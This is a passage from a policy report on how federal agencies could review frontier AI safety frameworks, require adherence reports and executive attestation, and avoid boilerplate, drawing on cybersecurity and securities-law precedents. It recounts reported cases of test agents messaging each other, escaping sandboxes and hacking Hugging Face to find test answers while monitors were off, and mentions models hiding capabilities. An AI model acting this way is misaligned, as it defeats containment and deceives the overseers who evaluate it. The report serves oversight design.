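Some organisations can test models for particular dangers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both promote their work. But because the developers can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press reported, the evaluators' role is closer to consulting than to auditing.

The government also needs an agreed method to accredit assessors against, and there isn't one for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. If testers check only the final booking, they can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Two competent firms could therefore test the same agent and reach opposite conclusions, and the agency would have no rule for choosing between them.

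Outside firms are already useful for narrower questions. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions concern work that could be harmless or dangerous, such as a method of making a compound. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them, and the best got roughly 67 percent right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might have a dangerous use. A reviewer could use that result to question a developer's claim that training a model to refuse is a sufficient chemical safeguard.

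DualChem kept its questions private so that models couldn't learn them in training. But in 2025 Meta, which develops models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale, which helps the government test them. Before using such a test in a purchase, an agency should find out who can see the questions and make sure no bidder can.

### Costs and tiers from defence cybersecurity

The best precedent with numbers is the Pentagon's system for checking contractors' cybersecurity. After audits showed that suppliers' own assurances were unreliable, the department created the three levels of confidence that Schoemaker describes. These levels would apply fairly easily to a framework.

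| Confidence | What the Pentagon did | What a framework reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Accepted the supplier's self-assessment | Accept the developer's own account of how it meets each element |
| Medium | Reviewed the supplier's security plan and interviewed the supplier | Read the framework and test reports, then question the staff who ran the tests |
| High | Confirmed on site that the supplier had put the plan into practice | Inspect the logs on site and repeat a sample of the tests |

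A low-confidence check might be enough for an agency that uses a model to summarise public web pages, but an agency that uses one to defend its networks should want the highest level of confidence. If both use the same model, one thorough review could serve both.

The Pentagon then first planned a much stricter programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which most suppliers would have needed an on-site audit before they could bid. A later, narrower plan cut the number of suppliers that needed an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. CMMC requirements reached new contracts only in November 2025, nearly six years after the department published the first version. A frontier programme would involve far fewer companies, but it could also take years if it had to wait for a new profession of assessors.

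Outside certification costs two to three times as much as self-assessment. Schoemaker's cost figures came from a draft rule, but the department's final rule of October 2024 gave similar yearly costs. The department estimated that over three years at the middle CMMC level, a small company would pay about $37,000 for self-assessment or $105,000 for outside certification, and a larger one about $49,000 or $118,000. These estimates exclude the cost of fixing any problems the assessment finds.

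The ratio is more informative for AI than the amounts because it suggests that independent checking may add only modestly to the costs of a developer that already runs serious tests. For a developer that doesn't, the tests would be the main expense.

Frank Kendall, later Secretary of the Air Force, raised a different objection to CMMC, arguing that private assessors would decide which companies could bid and that this decision belongs to the government. FedRAMP, the programme for cloud services, avoids this problem by having a private assessor test the service and report to the government, where an official decides whether to authorise it. Framework reviews should work the same way.

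Schoemaker thinks outside audits worked for cloud services partly because each covered a single product rather than a whole company's practices, whereas a framework involves both. Private laboratories may therefore be well suited to testing a particular model, while a government team would be better placed to inspect how the company makes decisions. ARI similarly suggests a standing team for each developer, like those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks.

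### When the developer chooses and pays

An assessor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Without falsifying anything, it can agree to a narrow set of questions, accept a short testing period or describe a failed safeguard as an area for improvement. An assessor can also have close ties to a developer without any bad intent, as when SaferAI scored a framework it had helped to write.

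ARI proposes several protections. Developers would pay assessors through a fund run by the regulator. No assessor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and developers would have to change assessors periodically. If two assessors reached markedly different conclusions, the government would investigate. Assessors would lose most of their protection from lawsuits once the government relied mainly on their work.

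The revenue cap would be hard to apply in such a small market. If the cap were 20 percent, a firm that did no other work would need at least five clients. Twelve developers that each used one assessor could support only two such firms, and rotating between two firms would be a weak safeguard. Cybersecurity companies and research laboratories with other income could meet the cap more easily. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, which probably means a loose cap at first.

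A contracting officer can't create a national fund, but she can use a simpler version. The agency could choose the assessor and pay the fee from its own budget, or the developer could pay a fee that the contract fixes in advance. The assessor should send its report to the agency and the developer on the same day. The developer may correct factual errors, but its corrections should appear beside the original text. Otherwise the agency might see only the text that the developer and the assessor had negotiated.

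Having the government pay the reviewer doesn't guarantee independence either, because an agency eager to buy the model could pick a lenient firm. This is another reason to let a central office choose the reviewer.

### One review for every agency

A developer may sell the same model to 20 agencies. If each agency reviewed the framework separately, the government would pay for the same work 20 times, and the agencies might disagree about whether a given cyber threshold was acceptable. The developer would then have to maintain several versions or satisfy the strictest agency. FedRAMP exists largely to avoid this kind of repetition.

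A central review would produce savings across agencies, but it would also spread errors. If the reviewers overlooked a weak threshold for biological risk, every agency would rely on their mistake. A single office with early access to all the leading models would also attract thieves and lobbyists. Individual agencies should therefore be free to ask for more where their use is unusual. The central finding should expire after a year, or sooner if the framework changes.

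Tillipman suggests dividing the work in a way that reduces these risks. CAISI would publish the standards, accredited private assessors would run the tests in secure facilities, and the NSA would contribute its knowledge of threats through a classified annex. She wrote about evaluating models, but the arrangement would also work for frameworks.

For the cyber threshold, the public standard could require every framework to state which kinds of system the model must not be able to break into, and how much human help the threshold allows. An accredited laboratory would test the model against those kinds of system. The annex would hold the details that attackers could exploit, such as a particular foreign intelligence service's methods. A developer could read the standard and know what to put in its framework without being able to prepare for the specific tests.

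However, if the NSA kept adding secret conditions to the annex, it could gradually displace the public standard, and a framework might meet the whole public standard and still fail. The annex should only supply details for requirements in the public text, and a developer that fails because of it should be able to appeal to an official with the necessary clearance. Tillipman also accepts that CAISI lacks the money and legal backing to do its part, which only Congress can fully provide.

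### A contract signed before that system exists

An agency buying a model now can't wait for Congress. It could assemble a small review panel from CAISI, the national laboratories and its own security staff. Until there is a federal adequacy standard, the panel could answer the same few questions about each risk:

- How much harm could someone do with a model just below the threshold?
- Could a model above the threshold pass the test unnoticed?
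- Would the promised safeguards stop the attackers this agency worries about?
- Has another developer set a stricter threshold, and is there a good reason for the difference?

The answers would be expert opinions, and reasonable panels could differ. They would still be more useful than an officer's guess, and the next agency could reuse them. The contract might include these terms:

> Before award, the Contracting Officer shall name a Technical Reviewer for the framework, who shall give a written finding, with reasons, to the Contracting Officer and the Contractor. The Contractor shall let the Reviewer test each new model before supplying it, and shall consent to the Reviewer sharing the results with other federal agencies. Each year, an assessor chosen by the Contracting Officer shall check whether the Contractor has followed the framework. The assessor shall have no financial tie to the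 Contractor or its competitors apart from assessment fees. If no qualified assessor is available, government staff shall do the work. The Contracting Officer may rely on another agency's finding if it is less than 12 months old and covers the same version of the framework. The Contracting Officer decides whether to accept the framework, and shall record the reasons for departing from any finding. If the Reviewer can no longer do the work, the Contracting Officer shall name a replacement within 30 days, and the accepted framework stays in force until then.

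The solicitation should also list the panel's questions. If the questions affect who wins the contract and bidders learn of them only after the award, a losing bidder could protest that the agency judged its bid on undisclosed criteria.

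## Adherence reports and executive attestation

With yearly inspections, a developer that skips a test in January may not see an assessor until autumn, and may have released two more models by then. An adherence report, the developer's periodic account of how it followed its framework, fills the gap between inspections if it comes with evidence. It would be the seventh deliverable in the contract for Heron. Large developers already send summaries of internal risks to California about every three months, so a quarterly report would fit their routine. An attestation is a signed statement by a named executive that specified facts in the report are true.

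### What the report must contain

The developer shouldn't choose which promises to report on. When the agency accepts the framework, the two sides can number every commitment in it and attach the list to the contract. Each report then needs an entry for every number, and a missing entry is as easy to spot as a missing page. The report should contain:

- each commitment due in the period, and whether the developer met it
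- the evidence, with a date and document number so that a reviewer can ask for it
- each deviation, with the reason and the correction
- the latest result against each threshold, including results that came close
- every change to the framework

Many commitments apply only once a condition is met, such as a model reaching a certain level of autonomy, and these need the most care in an adherence report. If the developer thinks the condition wasn't met, the report should give the evidence and name the person who decided, because writing only "not applicable" could hide the most disputed decision of the quarter.

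### A one-page model

These entries are invented. They cover July to September 2027, when Marlow repeated its cyber test and then supplied Heron 5 under version 5.2 of its framework. A full report would have a row for every commitment.

| No. | Commitment | Result | Evidence | Deviation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Test cyber ability for at least 20 working days before supply | Met | Log 31: 22 days | None |
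| 7 | Filters stop 95 percent of test attacks before supply | Met on second attempt | Log 36: 91 percent in August, 97 percent in September | Marlow delayed supply until the second test |
| 9 | Monitor every test in which the model can use tools | Not met | Log 38: 46 of 48 tests | An old settings file left the monitor off. Staff noticed after nine days, reviewed both tests and deleted the file |
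| 12 | Responsible officer approves each release | Met | Decision of 17 September, with one written dissent | None |
| 15 | Hold a shutdown drill every quarter | Not met | Drill notes, 4 October | Four days late because staff were repeating the cyber test |
| 18 | Independent attempt to steal the weights every year | Not due | Next due in November | None |
| 21 | Extra safeguards if the model can work for a day without direction | Not triggered | Log 33: longest task took five hours. The head of testing decided on 2 September | None |

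| Threshold | Heron 4 | Heron 5 | Level that counts as crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: systems broken into, out of five | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Biological: laboratory steps novices got right | 22 percent | 41 percent | 50 percent |
| Automated research: pace compared with 2024 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |

Marlow made one change to its framework, replacing the firewall in its cyber test because the old one's flaws had become public. The contracting officer accepted the change on 12 August, and Heron 5 had the same result on both firewalls.

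The officer would probably start with commitment 9 and ask for the records of the two unmonitored tests. She might also ask when Marlow expects to cross the biological threshold, since the score has nearly doubled in one generation.

She should reject the report if an entry is missing or the evidence doesn't exist, but not because Marlow admits that it missed a commitment. If Marlow were penalized as heavily for admitting a failure as for concealing one, it would have little reason to admit anything. The agency can still act on the failure itself under the clause that Marlow broke.

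### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 shows why conditional promises need their own entries. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

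These safeguards protect against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding what it can do. OpenAI's older framework lists them among the requirements "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cyber, without mentioning any further condition. But the next column, which explains the risk, describes a High model escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

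OpenAI argued that this phrase made autonomy a condition for the safeguards. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Midas's reading of the list seems better, but disputes like this are likely when a framework puts its conditions in an explanatory column.

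The two sides also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI said the model had shown no long-range autonomy on proxy tests, which measure something related to the ability, and that internal experts agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Midas pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

OpenAI had treated uncertainty about cyber ability differently. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model's safety report, states that the company had no definitive evidence of High cyber capability but applied the safeguards anyway. OpenAI may have good reasons to be cautious about one ability and not the other, but a federal customer would want to read them.

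California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of December 2026, no authority appears to have published a finding on the allegation.

An adherence report would have needed an entry on the misalignment safeguards, with OpenAI's interpretation of the requirement, the proxy scores, the names of the people who decided, and the extent of the model's use inside the company. Internal use matters here because the requirement covers it, not public release. The report wouldn't have settled who was right, but the agency would have known that OpenAI was relying on a disputed interpretation. A contract can also require the developer to disclose any such interpretation before release. If nobody can measure whether a condition has been met, the contract should treat it as met.

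Midas made a simpler allegation in September. In its newer framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in several categories, including loss of control, but it didn't mention the tiers in its safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. It may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. In a numbered report, OpenAI would have had to supply the tiers or mark the commitment as missed.

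### What a report would have shown about the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do, and it ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough detail to work out what an adherence report would have needed to contain.

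| 2026 | What happened, by OpenAI's account | Entry the report would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May | A containment failure, who knew about it and who allowed the work to continue |
| 4 to 8 July | Agents overloaded an internal service. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed | Who approved the restart, and whether they knew what the other team had seen in May |
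| 8 to 13 July | Agents escaped again and attacked Hugging Face. The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these tests | The share of tests with monitoring, and a list of those without it |
| 19 to 21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity. It then connected them to the attack and disclosed its role | How OpenAI found out, and how long that took |

The monitoring entry might have mattered most. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If a report had listed high-risk cyber tests run without monitoring, a customer would have had an obvious reason to ask why.

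But a quarterly report would probably have arrived too late. If OpenAI had 30 days to report on April to June, its account of the May escape would have been due on 30 July, over two weeks after the attack. Preparing the report might have helped more than delivering it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. If someone had been asking every team about missed commitments that week, those leaders might have heard about the May observation. This is speculative, and an immediate incident notice would be a more reliable safeguard.

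OpenAI might also have been able to truthfully report no deviations. Its older framework required misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", and a company could argue that a test isn't a deployment. The argument OpenAI used in February would have been harder to repeat because these agents had worked for days without direction, as Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. He and other critics also thought the models had probably crossed the Critical cyber threshold, though Johnston acknowledged that the threshold's wording left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about it.

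An adherence report depends on a framework that covers models being tested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring that has become much broader since the attack and now covers most deployment settings and every internal deployment that uses tools. A contract should replace "most" with a list of exceptions. OpenAI might accept this, since it has asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

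Other sources of information had gaps. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require an incident report, partly because the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. METR and Redwood Research published an independent 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period left out the warning signs in May and June. A contract should let the agency choose the period that an outside reviewer examines.

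California's attorney general served a subpoena on 29 September and sued in November. California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office, and no court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported on the suit. The complaint also gives a different account of the discovery, in which OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. An agency with a contractual right to the original alert and its timestamp could check this without a subpoena.

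### Who signs, and what they sign for

The officer responsible for the framework is the best person to sign the report, because that officer has the authority to get answers from other teams. The chief executive should sign a separate, shorter statement that nobody restricted the officer's inquiry and that the report lists every decision in which someone overruled the officer. A chief executive who signed the whole report would probably be relying on the officer anyway.

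The knowledge standard determines how much work the signer has to do. If the statement is only "to the best of my knowledge", an officer who asks no questions can sign it honestly. A guarantee that everything is correct would punish an officer whom a subordinate had deceived. The sensible standard is knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, and the contract should specify the inquiry. The yearly anti-trafficking certificate takes a similar approach by requiring due diligence. For Marlow, the statement could be:

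> I am the officer responsible for the framework. I have read this report and checked the evidence for every missed commitment and a sample of the others. I have asked the heads of testing, security and monitoring in writing whether the report leaves out any deviation, threshold result or incident they know of, and I attach their answers. After this inquiry, I believe the facts in the report are true and that it omits nothing material, but I do not certify that any model is safe.

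The last sentence limits the attestation to facts. An officer can confirm that a test lasted 22 days, but experts may differ in judging whether the model poses an acceptable risk.

A false attestation could also expose the company to the False Claims Act, under which reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge.

In a standard clause, this statement would also have to satisfy 41 U.S.C. 1304, which generally requires either a specific statute or a written justification approved by the agency head. A term in a single contract may fall outside that restriction, but the drafter should confirm this with the agency's lawyers.

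### The nine defence contractors

In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general found security controls missing at nine contractors that had vouched for their own compliance. Some of their networks didn't require a second form of identification or strong passwords, and some contractors hadn't fixed known weaknesses, all of which any company could have checked for itself.

The sample was small and not random, so it doesn't show how many contractors fell short. The audit also faulted the government, because contracting offices had no process for verifying the controls. A company could therefore misreport its security for years without anyone noticing, whether it had lied or had never checked. The department's current certification programme combines assessments with a yearly affirmation of compliance by a senior company official.

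### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood and its accounts fairly present the company's finances. They must also have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the violation is willful.

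The evidence on the effects of executive certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the act, companies relied less on accounting adjustments to manage their reported earnings, reversing a long rise, but increasingly managed them through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. The study can't separate the effect of certification from that of the act's other reforms or the scandals themselves. Still, a developer might respond to attestation in a similar way, by reporting its tests accurately but choosing easier ones.

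Certification has also been a poor way to detect weak controls. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of control problems. Only a minority had reported those problems at the time, even though executives were certifying the reports and auditors were checking the controls.

In the summer of 2002, an earlier order made executives of the largest companies swear to their accounts. The evidence on how investors reacted is mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no clear effect on share prices, while Hirtle (2006) found that the shares of bank holding companies rose. Banks are hard for outsiders to assess, so investors may have learned more from their executives' sworn statements. The same could be true of AI developers.

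The criminal penalties are also difficult to apply. In 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, of charges that included false certification, even though several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud. Proving that an officer never sent the required questions to the head of testing is much easier than proving what the officer knew.

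### The secure-software form and its withdrawal

The federal government has tried attestation for software too. In March 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a form for companies that sold software to agencies. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested that the company consistently used certain secure development practices, such as checking for vulnerabilities. A company that couldn't attest to a practice could submit a plan for fixing the problem, and one with a suitable outside assessment could submit it instead of the attestation.

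Suppliers mostly signed the form without submitting evidence. In January 2025, President Biden ordered changes that would have made them submit supporting material for the government to check, but President Trump cancelled that plan in June. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the government-wide requirement, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Individual agencies may still use the form.

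There seems to be no public study of whether the form improved security, so its withdrawal doesn't prove that it failed. But OMB's criticism would also apply to a frontier attestation with only one signature under a list of good practices. Marlow's report is harder to dismiss as paperwork because an official can ask for Log 38 and compare it with the entry. One executive decision ended the form's government-wide mandate, as with the affirmative action order. An attestation written into a signed contract, however, would normally last until the contract ended or both sides changed it.

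### When lawyers weaken the framework

The most serious objection to a personal signature is that it may weaken the framework. Before an executive signs, lawyers will look for every promise the company might break. They may change "we will test for 20 days" to "we will test for an appropriate period" so that the executive can sign without worry. SB 53 already creates some of this pressure, as Anthropic's separate compliance framework suggests.

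This objection is persuasive if the developer can rewrite its framework alone, but much weaker if the contract sets minimum elements and freezes the accepted version. The lawyers then can't remove the 20-day test without the officer's agreement. They will still negotiate harder before award, which is a real drawback, but the agency would at least see which promises the company was unwilling to sign for.

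The contract can also give the lawyers less reason to worry. The executive should attest that the report is accurate, not that the company complied perfectly, so Marlow's officer can truthfully sign a report that marks commitment 9 as "not met". The contract should let the officer rely on written answers from colleagues unless there is reason to doubt them, and should give the company ten working days to correct an honest mistake after discovering it. Contract penalties should fall on the company. The officer would still face the criminal law on knowingly false statements to the government, which applies with or without an attestation.

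Even then, a developer might refuse to promise anything beyond the minimum. The contract could let it list more ambitious goals in a separate annex, which the executive doesn't sign for, as long as it doesn't move anything from the federal list there. If Marlow wanted to try monitoring every model in the company, it could put that goal in the annex, report on its progress and make it a binding commitment once the monitoring worked.

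## Keeping frameworks from becoming boilerplate

Marlow would file twelve quarterly adherence reports over its three-year contract. By the third year, the easiest way to write one would be to copy the last one and change the dates. Marlow could reuse old text in its framework and model reports too, and some of that text might still meet its acceptance criteria. The result would be boilerplate, text so general or so often reused that a reader learns little from it about the particular company or model.

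The best evidence on how this happens comes from the annual reports (10-Ks) that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### How company annual reports changed

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, studied 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The researchers counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75 percent of companies used that year, and as "sticky" if it repeated eight consecutive words from the company's previous report. The amount of each roughly tripled. Over the full period, boilerplate sentences made up 29 percent of the median report and sticky ones 67 percent. Names, dates and figures came to make up a smaller share of the text.

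The trend remained after the researchers allowed for companies' size, losses and number of business lines, so larger or more complicated companies don't fully explain it. The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics and found that three of them accounted for virtually all the growth. Each followed a new rule, one on the fair value of assets, one on internal controls, and one on risk factors (a section, required since 2005, in which a company describes its most significant risks).

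The most useful finding for a drafter is that low-risk companies added more text once the SEC required companies to describe their risks, and their text was more generic. Companies with volatile share prices had mostly described their risks already. The fair value rule worked better, apparently because companies had more freedom to write according to how much the subject mattered to them.

Dyer and colleagues measured wording but did not test whether reports had become less useful. They note that standard wording can even help, because an unusual statement stands out against it. Miller (2017), discussing the paper, also warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding.

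*Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications* (Brown and Tucker, 2011) measured how much companies changed the section of their annual reports in which managers explain the year's results. Companies whose business had changed a lot rewrote more, as the SEC intended. But between 1997 and 2006, companies changed the section less from year to year even as it grew longer, and share prices reacted less to the changes. *Litigation-Disclosure Modifications in the 10-K* (Li, 2023) confirmed regulators' concern that companies were also updating their litigation disclosures less.

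### Whether anyone still learns from the reports

Several studies have found that risk factor sections still contain useful information. Campbell and co-authors (2014) counted risk-related words and found that companies with more of them later had more volatile share prices, even after allowing for past volatility. Companies facing a danger such as heavy debt also wrote more about it. These sections can therefore help readers tell riskier companies from safer ones even when they are full of stock phrases.

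Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, tested whether share prices move more when companies describe their risks in specific terms. They used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times per word of each risk section. In 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011, the average section had about five such items per 100 words. Share prices moved more, up or down, when a company filed a more specific section. The effect was small, at about 0.08 percentage points for a typical difference in specificity, compared with an average move of 4 percent.

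The researchers checked for a hidden cause by applying companies' 2006 scores to the years before the SEC required the section. The scores predicted nothing in those years, so they probably don't just identify companies that investors always watch closely.

They also examined 627 cases in which Morgan Stanley analysts had given both an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of a company. A wide gap between the two should mean that the share price is hard to predict, but this held only for companies whose risk sections were specific. This evidence is weaker than the price data because it comes from one bank.

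The most striking evidence that changes in wording matter comes from *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), which compared company filings from 1995 to 2014. Over the following year, shares in companies that had changed their text most underperformed shares in those that had changed it least by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a month. For changes in the risk section, the gap reached 1.88 points. Yet prices barely moved on the day of filing.

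One of their examples is Baxter, a maker of medical products. In its report for 2009, Baxter changed a warning about possible further costs from its Colleague drug pump to a warning of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not react. Two months later, newspapers reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps and that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell more than 20 percent in two weeks.

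Brown and Tucker suggested that price reactions weakened because the text was becoming less useful. Cohen and colleagues argue that readers missed information that was there, and this explanation fits the later losses better. An agency could miss a similar edit to a cyber threshold, and it would have no share price from which to discover the mistake later.

### Modern slavery statements in Britain and Australia

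Safety frameworks are more like companies' statements on forced labour than like annual reports. Investors pay people to read annual reports, but few people have a financial reason to read a statement on forced labour.

Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires large companies to publish a yearly statement of the steps they have taken against slavery in their business and supply chains. As enacted, it lists six subjects that a statement "may include", such as risks, checks on suppliers and staff training. A company can also comply by stating that it has taken no steps. Under Australia's 2018 act, a statement must describe, among other things, the company's supply chains, the risks in them, what the company has done about those risks and how it judges whether that worked.

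The British results were poor. A 2019 independent review for the government cited an estimate that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying at all. In 2022, the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees corporate reporting, published research on 100 listed companies. About one in ten had no statement, and the researchers found only about a third of the available statements clear and easy to read.

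Making certain contents compulsory did not solve the problem in Australia. *Paper Promises?* (2022), by the Human Rights Law Centre and academic partners, examined 102 statements from companies that bought goods with well-known risks, such as rubber gloves from Malaysia. It found that 77 percent left out at least one compulsory subject and about half missed obvious risks. The group later found that about two thirds of the second year's statements still had gaps, and that companies had not kept more than half of the promises they made in the first year.

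These reviews can't show which law worked better, because they used different samples and questions and the Australian group deliberately chose risky industries. But a list of required subjects clearly doesn't guarantee useful answers. Australia's law, as enacted, had no fine for a deficient statement, whereas an agency can refuse to accept a deficient report. The second-year check is worth copying, because a reviewer can only find the broken promises by reading the previous year's statement.

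### Why the text drifts, and what applies to frontier developers

Fear of lawsuits pushes public companies to add text. Shareholders usually sue over bad news that a company left out, so adding a warning is an easy form of protection. Cohen and colleagues cite Nelson and Pritchard's finding that companies revised their cautionary language more when the risk of a lawsuit was high, but did not remove the old warnings when the risk fell. Vagueness can also create liability. In 2015, investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair for discussing competition without naming its competitor Overstock.

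Liability is a strong concern for frontier developers, but it probably makes their frameworks less specific rather than longer. Unlike an extra warning, which protects a company, an extra promise exposes it to liability, so lawyers may weaken a framework before an executive signs for it. A reviewer should therefore worry more about a framework that loses its specifics, as Google DeepMind's and xAI's did, than about one that grows longer.

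Companies also write vaguely to protect secrets. Hope and colleagues found that companies with more research spending, and so more to hide from competitors, wrote less specific risk sections. Specific wording had a statistically significant effect on share prices only among companies that reported no research spending. Frontier developers spend heavily on research, so their public frameworks will probably stay fairly vague whatever a contract requires. An agency should therefore look for specifics in the full version that only its reviewers see.

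Developers copying the government's wording is a greater risk than developers copying each other. Dyer and colleagues found particularly high levels of boilerplate in text about internal controls, where the law is fairly specific about what companies must write. If a solicitation includes a model paragraph on biological testing, every bidder may return that paragraph. The drafter should prescribe the facts a developer must supply and leave the wording to the developer. Copying between competitors is less of a danger because the market is so small. Thousands of public companies can use the same phrases without anyone noticing, but one reviewer can read a dozen frameworks side by side. Some copying would be welcome, such as several developers adopting the same cyber test.

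Some of a framework's text should stay the same every year, such as a promise to test for 20 days, because a framework is partly a set of rules. Reusing last year's text is a problem mainly in model reports and adherence reports, which describe events.

The last cause of boilerplate is that readers never respond. Cohen and colleagues cite a finding that investors downloaded the average annual report from the SEC's website only 28.4 times right after it was filed. Some readers get the text elsewhere, but a company could reasonably doubt that anyone would notice a careless paragraph. Earlier contractor plans often went unread too. An agency can remove this cause more easily than the others because there are so few frontier developers to respond to.

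### Remedies and the evidence for them

Hope and colleagues compared different kinds of specific detail and found that figures and dates were clearly linked to price reactions, while the names of people, places and organisations were not. Amounts of money and dates mattered most. A report must still name the model version, because a score is useless if nobody knows which model it belongs to, but a report with many names and few results would deserve little credit.

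Specific text can also reassure people more than it should. In the experiments in *Fruitless effort*, non-professional investors judged a company more favourably when it described its risk management specifically than when it didn't describe it at all. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports that people became more willing to invest when a company was specific about the causes of a risk, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. A precise account of how Marlow's filters work might similarly reassure a contracting officer even if the filters were weak, so she needs to know what share of attacks they stopped.

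The contract already requires a **marked comparison with the last version** when the framework changes, and the evidence supports requiring one for reports too. Cohen and colleagues used the SEC's download records to find cases in which many investors had downloaded both this year's report and last year's. In those cases, prices reacted more when the report was filed, and the later losses were smaller. Investors also coped better when the company itself drew the comparison, with words such as "compared to last year". People who download both reports may be more careful readers anyway, so this doesn't prove that a marked copy would help everyone, but software can produce one in seconds.

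**Reasons for unchanged text.** No study seems to have tested this device directly. The case for it rests on Brown and Tucker's idea that a report is suspect when it stays the same after the business has changed. Suppose Marlow's model reports for Heron 4 and Heron 5 both state that "our tests found no significant increase in biological risk", even though the share of laboratory steps that novices got right rose from 22 to 41 percent between the two. The sentence might be defensible, since the threshold is 50 percent, but Marlow should have to justify keeping it.

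The developer should have to justify leaving a paragraph unchanged only after something relevant has happened, such as an incident, a new model or a large change in a test score. If it had to justify every unchanged paragraph, it would soon write "no change was necessary" under each of them.

**Reviewer questions with written answers.** The SEC writes to companies whose reports seem deficient. One reviewer told Eagle Materials, a supplier of building products, that its warning about pension assets was "too broad and generic" and asked why the risk was particular to that company. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) found that companies that had received no such letter rewrote their risk factors more if the SEC had commented on those of the industry leader, a close rival or numerous peers. After a comment on the leader, the other companies' risk factors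 also became more specific, which made those companies less likely to receive a letter of their own.

This is the best-supported way to change what companies write, though the study measured text, not how well companies managed risk. The study also suggests an inexpensive method for a market of about a dozen developers. The reviewer could send a question to one developer, then circulate it to the rest without the answer or any confidential detail.

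The question has to be hard to answer with a stock phrase. An example is "Which laboratory steps account for the rise from 22 to 41 percent?" A request such as "Please provide more information on biological risk" is too easy to answer with another page of generalities.

**Frameworks should have fewer, more specific items.** The low-risk companies that padded their reports were answering a question that hardly applied to them. A developer whose model can't use tools would also pad its report if it had to write three pages on autonomous cyberattacks. It should be able to answer in two sentences and cite the test that supports its answer. The evidence for this approach is indirect, since Dyer and colleagues only suggest exploring better cutoffs for what matters.

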